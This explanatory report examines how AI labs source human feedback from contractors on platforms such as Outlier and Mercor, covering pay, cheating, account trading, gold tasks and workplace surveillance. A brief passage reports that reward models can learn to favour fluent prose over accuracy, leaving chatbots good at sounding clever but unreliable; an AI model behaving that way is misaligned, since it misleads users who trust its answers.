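# Cheating, chatbot use and surveillance among the contractors who train and test frontier AI models

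## Who the contractors are and how labs use their work

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, buy a lot of human work to train and test them. People rank a model's answers and correct its mistakes. They also write good answers for it to imitate, criteria for grading it and questions it may get wrong. This material is called human feedback. Most of the people who supply it are contractors, who work remotely, are paid by the task or the hour and usually are not employees. Companies known as platforms recruit, check and pay the contractors, and sell their work to the AI labs.

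AI labs rely on the judgment of contractors they rarely meet. A contractor working at home could ask a chatbot for the answer, click at random, let a relative use the account or post a client's secrets on a forum. Platforms monitor for all of this, and some record typing and mouse movements. Workers and privacy groups call the monitoring excessive and partly unlawful, while some researchers suspect that cheating is not the main problem with human feedback.

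### From laboratory to contractor

Scale AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2016, runs Outlier, the platform at the centre of the current dispute. The privacy group noyb published *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* alongside five legal complaints in October 2026. The report puts Outlier's workforce above 900,000 and names Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government among Scale's customers.

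In 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which cites Reuters. Meta invested $14.3 billion, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work, according to Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*. Scale was a supplier to most of the large laboratories, including Meta. Several clients that compete with Meta paused their business with Scale, and about a month after the deal Scale cut roughly 14% of its staff, according to Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*. In December 2026 it cut dozens more jobs from the team that serves laboratories such as OpenAI and Google. Dina wrote in July 2026 that Scale's business applications division was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months.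 Scale, the platform that has drawn the formal complaints, may therefore not remain typical of the trade.

Surge AI, a rival, recruits through a separate brand called DataAnnotation. The link was so obscure that Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* could report it only as speculation. Sacra's *Surge AI raises capital after profitability* gives Surge about 50,000 contractors and 130 employees in July 2025, or nearly 400 contractors per employee. At that ratio, employees can watch few contractors directly, so software has to do most of the checking.

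Mercor's three founders, all 19 at the time, started the company in 2023 to match engineers abroad with technology companies through AI-run interviews. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, so it switched to supplying them. This account comes from *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Dzieza, 2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine that also appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 data workers, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have bought from Mercor. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, started a programme in 2025 that steers its jobseekers towards the same kind of work.

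Human judgment also comes from two sources outside this chain. The first is research platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, which supply paid participants, mainly for studies and surveys. Anyone with a budget can post a task there, so outsiders can study cheating on these platforms far more easily than on Outlier or Mercor. The second is the labs' own employees. xAI has employed its own annotators, whom it calls AI tutors, and dismissed 500 of them on one Friday night in September 2025. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta drafted its own engineers to label data, which angered them considerably.

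### How many people, on what terms

The published headcounts measure different things. Mercor's network has more than five million experts, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), the announcement in which its chief executive valued the company at $20 billion. But the company told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals, or 0.6% of that number, work on the platform each week. Outlier's 900,000 also counts people on a platform and is a poor guide to how many have work on a given day. *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (Oxford Economics, 2025) estimates that nearly 200,000 people did this work in the United States in 2024, a figure meant to count each earner once, even those who work for several platforms. Scale AI hosts the study on its own site, which is a reason for some caution about its cheerful tone. In the study's survey of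 US annotators, 84% held at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the wider workforce, and 91% gave flexibility as a reason for doing the work.

Advertised pay runs from a few dollars an hour to several hundred. Recruiters offered attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Privacy International cites Kenyan annotators who earned $2 an hour or less around 2024 for the kind of work that paid $10 to $25 in the United States. Rates for generalists in rich countries have fallen. Mercor dismissed thousands of contractors who earned $21 an hour and offered to take them back at $16, according to *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by circe, a research engineer at a language-model company.

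Contractors can also earn much less than the advertised rate. circe describes a friend's work on Outlier, which began after two hours of unpaid onboarding and an hour-long webinar. The friend writes a mathematics question with a single final answer, and a model that has been given the answer tries to reconstruct the reasoning. The friend marks the first wrong line and supplies the correct step, and the model tries again from there, usually until the third or fourth correction. The advertised rate is $50 an hour. But half the assigned tasks are reviews of other people's questions, which pay $25 an hour, and if the model solves a question quickly, the platform deems it too easy and pays nothing. Someone who spent two hours reviewing and two hours writing, including one hour on a question deemed too easy, would earn $100 for four hours' work, or $25 an hour, half the advertised rate.

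Contractors paid by the hour also face uncertainty, because the amount of work varies. A copywriter whom Dzieza calls Katya signed a contract with Mercor, agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer, and joined a project of several hundred people. The project stopped two days later. Managers on such projects announce new tasks half an hour ahead, and workers drop what they are doing to claim some before the tasks run out. Projects have code names, and the customer is called only "the client". Contracts forbid workers who guess the client's identity from sharing it, even with colleagues.

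Because the workers are contractors, the platform owes them no fixed hours and can end the relationship with a message. Outlier sent circe's friend a message saying that his account was deactivated and that it could not give details of the violation. noyb argues that platforms often wrongly classify workers as self-employed to get round labour law, and that these workers tend to lose social benefits as a result.

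### One ranking, followed into a model

Labs first train language models on huge quantities of ordinary text, without human labels. They then use human feedback, most often comparisons of the model's answers, to train the model to answer questions usefully.

Suppose a contractor sees a user's question about crossing a city by rail, with two answers from a model underneath. Answer A is warm and fluent, but its route includes a change between two lines that never meet. (Dzieza mentions this sort of error in models that can pass advanced physics exams.) Answer B is rather dull but gives a route that works. The contractor checks both routes on a map and chooses B. Often the contractor must also rate accuracy, tone and harmfulness separately, or write a sentence of explanation.

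That click goes into a dataset with many others, which the laboratory uses to train a second model, called the reward model. The reward model takes a question and an answer and produces a single number. Training adjusts it until the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers than the answers they passed over. Once it predicts people's choices well enough, the laboratory uses it to score answers that nobody has read, because paying people to judge every answer during training would be far too slow and expensive. The main model then writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards the kind of answer that scored well, usually with a penalty for differing too much from its original version.

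So the contractor never teaches the main model about rail routes directly. The reward model learns from the pattern in many people's choices. If most of them check the map, it has some chance of learning to favour accuracy, but if most go by the prose, it will learn to favour prose. There is some sign that this has happened. Dzieza reports a worry in the industry that chatbots trained on such ratings had become very good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much practical use.

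### Checklists and test questions

A computer can check whether a program runs, but no similar test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed checklists, called rubrics, of what counts as good work in their fields. Some contractors write rubrics, some grade them, and others use them to judge a model's answers or to write the ideal answer.

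In more elaborate projects, contractors first build a whole imaginary workplace. Dzieza describes teams at Mercor that produced a hundred or more files for a fictional business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team then used the files to write "stumpers", questions that the model gets wrong. In an invented example, the board asks whether the mine's grid connection can also carry a 15-megawatt data centre. A spreadsheet lists the connection's capacity as 50 megawatts and the mine's peak load as 32. The minutes of a later meeting mention, in passing, a new rock crusher that will draw another 6. That leaves 12 megawatts, so the answer is no, but a model that reads only the spreadsheet will calculate 18 and answer yes.

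The professional who wrote the question might attach this checklist:

| What the model's memo does | Points |
|---|---|
| Concludes that the site needs a larger grid connection | +5 |
| Puts the shortfall at 3 megawatts | +3 |
| Names the minutes as the source for the crusher's load | +2 |
| Advises signing a customer before securing the extra power | −4 |

A memo that reaches the right conclusion and gives the right shortfall but doesn't mention the minutes scores 8 out of 10. A memo that relies on the spreadsheet and urges the board to sign at once scores −4.

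The laboratory can use the question and checklist as training material, by feeding the score back to the model as a reward, or as an evaluation, by keeping them out of training and using them only to measure what the model can do. Largely the same people write both. Mercor sells evaluations as well as training data, and a December 2026 listing for Mercor, AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, offered $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing tests built on real mineral-exploration data. A dishonest contractor can therefore damage evaluations as well as models, and a test question that leaks into training data may measure little more than whether the model remembers it.

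### Four ways the work can go wrong

The rail question shows at least four separate problems that need different remedies, though people in this field often treat them as one problem called "fraud" or "quality."

A contractor comparing two answers may pick one after a glance, or pick the one on the left every time. This is careless work, or spam if the contractor makes no attempt at the task. It damages the dataset, which then records judgments that nobody made.

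Someone other than the registered worker may do the ranking, such as a relative or a stranger who has bought the account. That person may rank carefully, but a client who paid the platform for the opinion of a physician or a native Dutch speaker has not received it.

The contractor may paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. An AI-assisted answer is any work to which a chatbot materially contributed, and it is unauthorised only if the rules forbade the help. A face scan can catch someone using a borrowed account, but it can't detect chatbot use by the account's owner.

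Lastly, the contractor may do the ranking honestly and well, then post a screenshot of it. That discloses confidential material, perhaps an unreleased model's answers or the client's name. Inspecting the submitted work won't reveal the leak.

These jobs consist largely of dealing with AI, so permitted and forbidden AI help must be distinguished carefully. A contractor who writes questions to stump the client's model has to try them on it repeatedly. A client might also allow a grammar checker, or ask people to edit a draft that a model wrote. Dzieza found that all the data companies strictly prohibit using AI to do the work itself, and met a retail specialist who had done so. Her job was to make a model fail at building an inventory dashboard. Short of time, she asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her question so that they could not answer it, then had another chatbot make the wording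 sound more human. Her assignment required her to talk to a model, but she broke the rules by having chatbots design and disguise the question. A survey that asks contractors only whether they "use AI at work" would not distinguish her from a colleague who followed the rules.

People fall into three camps on what to do. Platforms say they sell verified human work and cannot verify it without checking on the people who do it. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale also says it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Critics such as noyb argue that the platforms collect far more data about their workers than verification could justify, and that much of this collection is illegal in Europe. A third group, mostly researchers, argues that most unreliable feedback comes from honest people who face vague instructions, short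 deadlines and questions on which reasonable people disagree, so catching every cheat would leave most of the problem unsolved.

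## The platforms' case: what they check, what they record and why

The first argument for monitoring is that contractors who get a fixed sum per task earn more by finishing sooner, and the client can't see how they reached their answers. Chatbots have made this problem worse because they can produce a plausible answer to most tasks in a few seconds, at almost no cost.

### The temptation to cheat

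Workers told researchers that Outlier usually allowed about twenty minutes for a task and halved the pay of anyone who took longer (Carrer 2026, *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*). If a task paid $10, a contractor who finished in 19 minutes would earn about $32 an hour, but one who spent three more minutes checking a source would get $5 for 22 minutes' work, or less than $14 an hour.

Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied Outlier for two years, told Reuters that workers had described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to Bot Mutiny. Someone working all 24 hours would have 7.2 minutes per task, so either the tasks were very short or the bonus encouraged people to rush or share an account.

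Suppose a contractor who earns $30 an hour honestly on $10 tasks can get a passable answer from a chatbot in four minutes. Using it saves 16 minutes a task, worth $8. If the platform catches a share *p* of cheated tasks, and a contractor who is caught loses the account and *L* in future earnings, cheating is profitable whenever $8 is more than *p* × *L*. A contractor who expects another $600 of work has a reason to stay honest once the platform catches more than about 1.3% of cheated tasks. If the project will probably end in two days, with $60 of work left, the platform has to catch more than about 13%.

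These figures are invented, but the relationship between them explains much of what platforms do. A platform can deter cheating by catching more of it or by making the account worth more to its owner. Projects often stop without warning, as Katya's did, which makes the account worth less, so the platform needs more surveillance to deter cheating equally well.

In Dzieza's report on Mercor, which 凤凰网 carried in Chinese, a retail specialist asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help after managers had cut the time allowed for each task from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. Her story supports the platforms' claim that contractors are tempted to use chatbots, but it also suggests that the platforms partly control how strong the temptation is.

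### What the client is paying for

When a contractor picks the better of two rail routes, the dataset records the same click whether they checked a map, guessed or asked a chatbot. The client is paying them to check the map. This matters less when the client wants ordinary text, which a model can generate. But AI labs need rubrics more than raw text, according to *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with Mercor's chief executive, and Mercor pays poets $150 an hour for their judgment. A poet who submits a chatbot's verdict as their own charges that rate for something the lab could have got from a chatbot for a few cents.

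A chatbot standing in for a contractor is also likely to be least reliable where the laboratory most needs help, because contractors often work on questions that current models get wrong. If a chatbot wrongly treats two rail lines as connected, it will probably rate an answer that tells the traveller to change between them more highly, and the reward model will then learn the mistake as if it were a human preference. Dzieza reports that data companies present their product as verified human expertise that can serve as a reliable standard of truth, and that their employees describe keeping AI-generated material out of it as a constant battle.

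A platform has to give clients some proof of where the work came from, because without it an honest platform would have trouble charging more than a dishonest one. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023, updated July 2024) states that the company may share personal information with clients to show that it has confirmed a contributor's identity.

Clients also want secrecy, sometimes to protect users' privacy rather than a commercial advantage. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked internal documents, that human reviewers read prompts from real ChatGPT users to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information. Anyone whose medical worries appear in such a chat has an interest in stopping the reviewer from posting a screenshot of it.

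Scale gave much the same reasons when it answered noyb's complaints. According to Popular AI, Scale told Reuters that verification and monitoring protect against fraud, keep clients' material confidential and ensure accurate payment. Scale also denied selling contributors' personal data or using it to train customers' models. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Scale told The Register that the claims were unfounded and inaccurate and that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent.

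The claim about disclosure holds up fairly well for some of the checks. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which applies to Outlier, discloses the collection of identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, and the sharing of data with advertising networks. It is much vaguer about what Scale collects while contributors work. Its list of automatically collected data includes IP addresses, device identifiers, browser types and similar details, but doesn't mention typing or mouse movements. The policy refers readers to a separate cookies policy for more.

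### Identity checks and the trade in accounts

A new contractor first has to prove who they are. Outlier uses Persona, an identity verification company. The contractor photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or records a video, and software measures the face and compares it with the picture on the document. Amazon, which also uses Persona for some checks, explains in *About Facial Data* that the purpose is to determine whether a live person is present and whether their face appears to match the document.

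Scale's policy allows the company to repeat the process "at regular intervals" after sign-up and to keep the resulting data for up to two years after the contributor last uses the service. Contributors may have an alternative to the face scan "under certain circumstances", which the policy doesn't describe. The rules seem to have tightened fairly recently, since the July 2024 version of Outlier's policy asked for identity documents only in certain instances and had no passage about measuring faces.

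The best reason for such checks is a black market in accounts. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Spain or Canada can earn far more than one registered in Kenya, even if the same person does the work. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, traced the trade through Facebook and WhatsApp groups, where members offered accounts on Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and other platforms.

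One of the reporters' invented characters, "Bartolome", had a Spanish phone number and Spanish identity papers. A man with a Kenyan number, who called himself Felix, offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. Felix used a residential proxy, a service that routes internet traffic through somebody's home connection, so that he would appear to be connecting from an ordinary Spanish household. Platforms can recognise most commercial VPNs because their addresses are well known. Outlier sent a code to Bartolome's phone and then asked for his photo ID, and the reporters stopped there. Felix told them he obtained ten accounts a day this way.

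The reporters then tried to buy an account but never got one. They paid a seller $70, then $30 for a "fraud extension", and he asked for another $50. They also advertised for people to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, and six people in Kenya replied. One said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him half its earnings. Another, who specialised in mathematics, sent images showing work on an Italian account through an Italian proxy.

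A worker might accept 40% because it can still be far more than local annotation work pays. The would-be seller mentioned an account that paid $35 an hour. A Kenyan worker would receive $14 of that, seven times the $2 that Privacy International cites as a top rate for some Kenyan annotators. The account's owner would collect the other $21 without doing any of the work.

Much of this evidence consists of boasts by people trying to make a sale, at least one of whom was a swindler. It shows that a market exists and that some participants know something about Outlier's defences, but it gives little indication of how many accounts have changed hands. It also doesn't show that the hidden workers do bad work. Several claimed real skill in mathematics or science, and they had an obvious reason to keep the quality up, since poor work leads to suspension. Even if the work is good, a laboratory that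 ordered the judgments of native Italian speakers may have bought those of a mathematician in Nairobi, and its confidential material is now on the computer of someone who never signed the contract.

Account sales also weaken every other check, because a suspended contractor can come back under another name. In the earlier example, losing an account cost the contractor $600 in future work. If a replacement costs $100, the loss shrinks to roughly $100, and the platform has to catch 8% of cheated tasks instead of 1.3%.

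A single face scan at sign-up would not have stopped Felix. Bartolome was a willing accomplice with a genuine document and a matching face, so he could have passed the scan and then handed over the password. Repeated scans are harder to evade because the owner has to be available whenever the platform asks. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaints against Scale include the objection that Outlier repeated the checks without explanation. The repetition is intrusive, but it is also the part of the process most likely to catch a rented account. But an owner who keeps a phone nearby can still pass each scan and return the account to the person doing the work.

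### Interviews and skills tests

The platforms also check whether contractors can do the work. Mercor built its AI interviewer to run structured 20-minute video assessments, according to Contrary Research. A later version, a male voice called Melvin, asked Katya specific questions about her résumé. Mercor also required a background check. Scale's policy allows it to use video and audio recordings of contributors to check their skills and identity.

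These tests address false credentials. A fake tax lawyer may struggle to discuss a case from her own résumé, and a camera makes it harder to send a friend in her place. An applicant can still read a chatbot's suggestions from a second screen, although the pauses might give this away. Neither the interview nor the background check measures diligence, and a specialist who interviews well may be tired, bored or short of time three months later, by her fortieth rubric.

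### Gold tasks

Platforms can check work over time by mixing in gold tasks, whose answers they already know. These look like ordinary questions, so the contractor doesn't know which ones are tests. Crowdsourcing services have long used this method because it is cheap and requires no information about the person beyond their answers.

Suppose a platform gives each contractor 20 gold tasks, each a choice between two answers, and requires at least 16 correct. Someone who guesses, with a 50% chance of being right on each task, passes about 0.6% of the time. A careful worker with a 90% chance of being right on each task passes 95.7% of the time. Among 1,000 guessers and 1,000 careful workers, about 6 guessers would pass and about 43 careful workers would fail.

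The pass mark and the quality of the questions both matter a great deal. The last column below covers an honest, attentive worker whose answers match the official ones only 75% of the time because some questions are debatable.

| Pass mark | Guesser passes | Careful worker passes | Honest worker on debatable questions passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 98.9% | 61.7% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 95.7% | 41.5% |
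| 18 of 20 | 0.02% | 67.7% | 9.1% |

Raising the pass mark from 16 to 18 rejects almost a third of the careful workers and almost no additional guessers, since hardly any guessers reach 16. If the questions are debatable, even a pass mark of 16 rejects more than half of the honest workers.

Gold tasks also miss people who cheat only some of the time. Someone who works carefully on three questions out of four and clicks at random on the fourth gets about 80% of the gold tasks right and passes the 16-mark test 63% of the time. A chatbot user may do better still. If the chatbot gets 90% of the gold tasks right, they can't distinguish its user from the careful worker. A platform could use gold tasks that chatbots get wrong, but good ones take hours to write and become useless once contractors recognise them or newer models learn to solve them.

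The method doesn't suit every kind of work, either. A rubric for a mining company's grid connection has no single correct version. And if one task in ten is a test, a contractor has to complete 200 tasks before the platform has its 20 results, and a short project may be over by then.

### Comparing and reviewing the work

Platforms also check work without known answers by giving the same question to several contractors and looking for those who disagree with everyone else. If three contractors each have a 90% chance of choosing the better rail route, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Two careful contractors will agree on 82% of such questions, but a guesser will agree with either of them on only half, a difference that is clear after a hundred shared questions.

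The comparison relies on contractors making mistakes independently. Three contractors who ask the same chatbot will agree more often than three careful people, including on the chatbot's errors, so the cheats may look like the most reliable workers on the project. An expert who notices a problem that two colleagues missed looks unreliable.

Platforms pay other people to review longer work. At Mercor, contractors later in the process review the tasks. At Outlier, contractors such as circe's friend review each other's questions. A competent reviewer can spot errors that can't be found in a typing log, such as a wrong calculation or a rubric that rewards the wrong conclusion. But reviewers also have deadlines and access to chatbots, and they can tell little from a correct solution about who wrote it.

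Mercor also sometimes uses AI models to flag low-effort or tired contributors by comparing their work with expert-written rubrics and evaluations, according to Rosa Del Mar (2026). This saves money and covers every submission. But a model may then help decide whether a person has put enough effort into correcting models, and it is likely to be least reliable on questions it can't answer itself.

### Watching the writing

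None of the checks so far reliably shows whether a good answer came from a person. To find out, the platform has to either examine the text for signs of a chatbot or watch it being entered.

An AI-text detector estimates how likely it is that a model wrote a passage. It needs only the submission, so it intrudes less than screen recording. But it can't show how the text was produced, and researchers dispute how often it wrongly flags human writing. Contractors can also run this kind of check on their own work, as the retail specialist did when she had a chatbot check her own question for signs of AI.

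A typing log gives more direct evidence because it can record the time of each keystroke, deletion and paste. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs seven and a half minutes for a 300-word answer, so if all 300 words arrive within a second, the contractor has pasted them. People composing their own text also tend to stop, delete and go back to earlier sentences, while people copying from another screen tend to type steadily from start to finish.

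A large paste may come from a chatbot, a word processor or the contractor's own notes. Many people write long answers outside the browser because they have lost work to a crashed page. Typing logs are best at catching dishonest contractors who don't expect them, because one who does can read a chatbot's answer off a phone and retype it with a few deliberate corrections. That takes seven and a half minutes plus the time to ask the question, still well under twenty.

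Outlier has described its methods only in general terms. A spokesperson told AlgorithmWatch that the company uses layered safeguards, including "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection". This could cover typing, mouse movements, login locations or all three.

### Screenshots and activity scores

Outlier also records the screen on some projects. Popular AI describes a notice dated 19 August 2026 that allows the platform to take an image about once a minute and, in some circumstances, to record video. The images can show other tabs, notifications and private messages. Scale deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and can keep video for 90 days, with some exceptions. The tool can't use the webcam or microphone, and it doesn't capture keystrokes beyond what is visible on the screen.

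Scale says that contributors start the recording themselves, and that those who refuse may keep their accounts and take unmonitored projects. But they can't start or continue paid sessions on projects that require recording.

The tool takes one image a minute, so if a contractor opens a chatbot for 20 seconds, there is about a one-in-three chance that an image will show it. After five such visits, the chance of at least one image showing the chatbot is about 87%. The tool can also reveal someone copying a client's instructions into a forum post, and it gives both sides some evidence in a dispute over hours.

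Screen recording will miss a chatbot used on a phone, and a photograph of the screen taken with that phone. It also can't always distinguish permitted chatbot use from forbidden use, because a contractor whose job is to stump the client's model will have a chat window open for much of the day. Scale's privacy policy also allows it to collect task-related material that contributors post on other platforms, which could help it find leaks that the recording missed.

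Mercor monitors its contractors more continuously. It requires them to install Insightful, a program that tracks their computer activity and measures working time to the second. Contractors who type nothing for several minutes get a message asking whether they have been working, and the company may deduct pay for time the software classes as unproductive. Dzieza reports that companies defend such software as necessary to record hours accurately and to prevent cheating, by which they mean the use of AI.

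The software's obvious weakness is that contractors can turn it off. Chris, a television writer who worked for Mercor, stopped the clock while he read the instructions, and again when he ran over the time limit, so that he would appear faster than he was. The retail specialist turned the software off before she consulted her chatbots. Insightful's records therefore missed his unpaid work and her cheating. Activity scores are also a poor measure of work that is mainly reading and thinking, since a lawyer studying a 40-page contract may not touch the keyboard for half an hour.

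In July 2025 xAI told the tutors who train its chatbot, Grok, to install a similar program called Hubstaff. Those without a company laptop had until 11 July to install it on their own computers, according to ITC.ua's *Elon Musk forced Grok developers to install software to track work activity* and The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company's Employees Under Surveillance*, which credits Business Insider. Hubstaff can collect website addresses, track which programs are running, record keystrokes and mouse movements, and take automatic screenshots, though xAI may have used only some of these features. After journalists contacted xAI, the company changed its terms and told employees they could wait.

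xAI's tutors were its own employees, so the company could in principle avoid monitoring their personal computers by giving everyone a laptop. A platform with 900,000 contractors, many of whom will work for a few weeks, can hardly do the same. This is a reasonable argument for some kind of software on the contractor's own machine. It is a weaker argument for leaving that software free to look at everything else on it.

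### What researchers found on Outlier

The most detailed outside evidence about a platform's monitoring comes from *Surveillance at scale*, a report published on 15 October 2026 by DiPLab, Le Bonniec's research group on digital labour, and Reversing.Works, a collective that does technical analysis to support gig workers. They interviewed 35 Outlier workers in Europe and identified 16 software tools that collected data about them, according to Carrer. The complaints noyb filed twelve days later cite up to 19 trackers. Both groups are independent of Scale but not neutral, because they support noyb's complaints, as Rijo notes.

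A tracker is code on a web page that sends information about the visitor to the site's owner or another company. The researchers found that some trackers on Outlier recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The researchers could turn the resulting file into a video of a whole work session, a technique called session replay. Other trackers, associated with companies including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, received IP addresses, identifiers and details of the pages that workers visited.

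Researchers analysed the browser traffic of 11 workers and studied 94 instruction manuals, according to *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). ChatGPT-6 wrote this synthesis, so it is best treated with some caution. A browser can log every request a page makes, including its destination and often the data inside it. Such a log is good evidence that a worker's browser contacted Facebook, but it can't show what Facebook did with the information or whether the worker had earlier accepted cookies. Eleven workers are enough to show that the trackers ran on some people's computers, but not to estimate how many of Outlier's contractors had the same experience.

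Carrer reports that the tools send workers' data to outside companies, including the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and GroqCloud. According to Hetzscholdt's synthesis, Persona lists all three among the companies that may process data on its behalf, and marks their involvement as conditional. If Carrer's finding comes from that list, it shows that Persona might send some identity data to an AI developer, but not that it did so for any Outlier worker.

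Session replay could serve the platforms' stated purposes. A reviewer could check whether an answer was typed sentence by sentence or pasted in all at once, and could use the recording to settle a dispute about hours. Like a typing log, though, it doesn't capture what a worker does on a separate phone. Companies also commonly use session replay to find out where visitors get stuck on a website, and a recording made for that purpose may never reach anyone who investigates fraud. Scale says its screen-monitoring tool doesn't log hidden keystrokes. This doesn't contradict the researchers, because the trackers on Outlier's web pages are a separate system.

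The incentive argument can justify quite a lot of checking, but it can't justify the advertising trackers. Telling TikTok or LinkedIn that a contractor has opened a page doesn't help reveal a borrowed account or a chatbot-written answer. Scale says in its policy that it shares personal information with social media and advertising networks to market and advertise its services on other sites.

### Suspension

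Outlier's notice for projects with screen monitoring says that automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld payment, and that a single image may be enough in severe cases. A spokesperson told AlgorithmWatch that the company promptly investigates flagged accounts and deactivates them as necessary.

Suspension seems to hurt the account traders. A man in Kenya who called himself Mugo and said he managed a team of workers complained to AlgorithmWatch's reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier had noticed many more bans and active investigations of the Facebook rings.

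Mugo was sure his proxies had not given him away, and he wanted to know what had. "I have not figured out what the issue is", he wrote. The best argument for Outlier's practice of closing accounts without giving details, as it did with circe's friend, is that explanations would teach people like Mugo how to avoid the next suspension. But an honest contractor who isn't told the reason can't respond to it. A platform could reduce this harm by having someone who was not involved in the original decision review the evidence, without telling the contractor which signal led to the suspension.

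## The critics' case: what workers and privacy groups object to

Krista Pawloski, who finds work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, has heard that platforms won't explain suspensions because an explanation would help scammers. She doesn't accept this, because "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people". She objects that honest workers bear much of the burden of catching cheats. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union, which belongs to the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes her remark.

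### Suspended without a reason

The union and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 31% had experienced a suspension, and 88% of that group received no pay while it lasted.

One former Outlier worker logged in one February to find their account suspended for violating community guidelines. Support replied with what read like a template. The worker wrote to a favourite manager to say goodbye, and the manager got the account reinstated after the worker had gone three months without work. The worker concluded that an automated flag had caused the suspension, but this was a guess, as they never saw the evidence. The reinstatement suggests that getting back in could depend on knowing a manager.

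A worker in India fared worse, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. The worker compared pairs of answers for Outlier for about five hours a day over around three days, and earned $20 to $30. After that, the worker received an email announcing a policy breach and a suspension, and Outlier paid nothing. The company replied when AlgorithmWatch put allegations of wage theft to it, but didn't answer the specific questions. An outsider can't tell whether the worker broke a rule, and apparently the worker couldn't either.

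These accounts can't show how common such cases are. The union tested its questionnaire on members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks, where people with a grievance may be more likely to respond. If suspended workers were three times as likely as others to fill it in, a 31% share in the survey would correspond to about 13% of the workforce. The survey could also understate the share, since people who lost their accounts for good may have left those networks. The report also contains some slips (it describes the 31% as "nearly a quarter"), so its figures are approximate. AlgorithmWatch's reporters contacted more than 200 workers on four continents and interviewed over 50, gathering a wide range of stories but no estimate of frequency.

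### Scores that workers can't see or contest

Only 14% of the union's respondents thought their employer had made it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. Half called the standards somewhat unclear, and 36% called them very unclear. A worker at Digitive, a subcontractor on Google projects, couldn't get a clear answer about what data the company was collecting or why.

Contesting a score can be as hard as understanding it. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business had an answer marked down by a reviewer who had no such expertise. The platform had an appeal process, but appeals take effort, and managers often advised workers to raise their average by submitting more good work instead. That may be sensible advice for someone who wants to keep the account, but it leaves the mistaken mark in place, and the reviewer never finds out about it.

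European workers can ask a company for the data it holds on them. According to Popular AI, noyb alleges in its complaints that four contributors did so and got no answer, and Scale disputes the complaints as a whole. *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers* (De Los Santos, Do and colleagues, 2024) describes the same imbalance in gig work generally. A client can use performance data to accuse a worker, who often has no official record to answer with.

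Platforms reply that openness would help cheats. Gold tasks do have to stay hidden for that reason, but the argument is weaker for pass marks. A cheat would gain much less from knowing that the pass mark is 16 out of 20, and an honest worker who scored 15 would learn how close their account is to suspension.

### More recording than the check needs

Privacy groups argue that a platform should collect only what it needs to verify the person and the work. Le Bonniec says in noyb's announcement of the complaints that people would find such surveillance unacceptable in any other kind of job in the European Union. *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata* (Nag, 2026), an article in the Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen, reports that DiPLab's interviewees often had to hand over biometric data.

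If an Outlier project captures the screen once a minute, someone who works on it 20 hours a week produces 1,200 images a week, from a home computer they probably also use for banking and messages. Outlier doesn't need any of that private material to judge the submitted work. Scale could reply that cheats usually keep the chatbot in another tab, so a tool that recorded only the task window would miss it. That seems right, but the tool also misses chatbots on phones, so it may expose everyone's private life mainly to catch careless cheats.

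The objection is much weaker against identity checks than against the advertising trackers, which don't verify anyone's identity. Platforms automate sign-up to grow quickly, and without face checks the trade in accounts that AlgorithmWatch investigated would probably be larger.

### Agreeing when you need the money

Scale says contributors agree to its practices, but critics answer that the agreement means little when workers who refuse lose the income. Clara, a pseudonymous Italian worker whom Carrer interviewed, spent two years on Outlier. She started when she was a student with no job, was moving house and needed money for rent. In the union's survey, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance.

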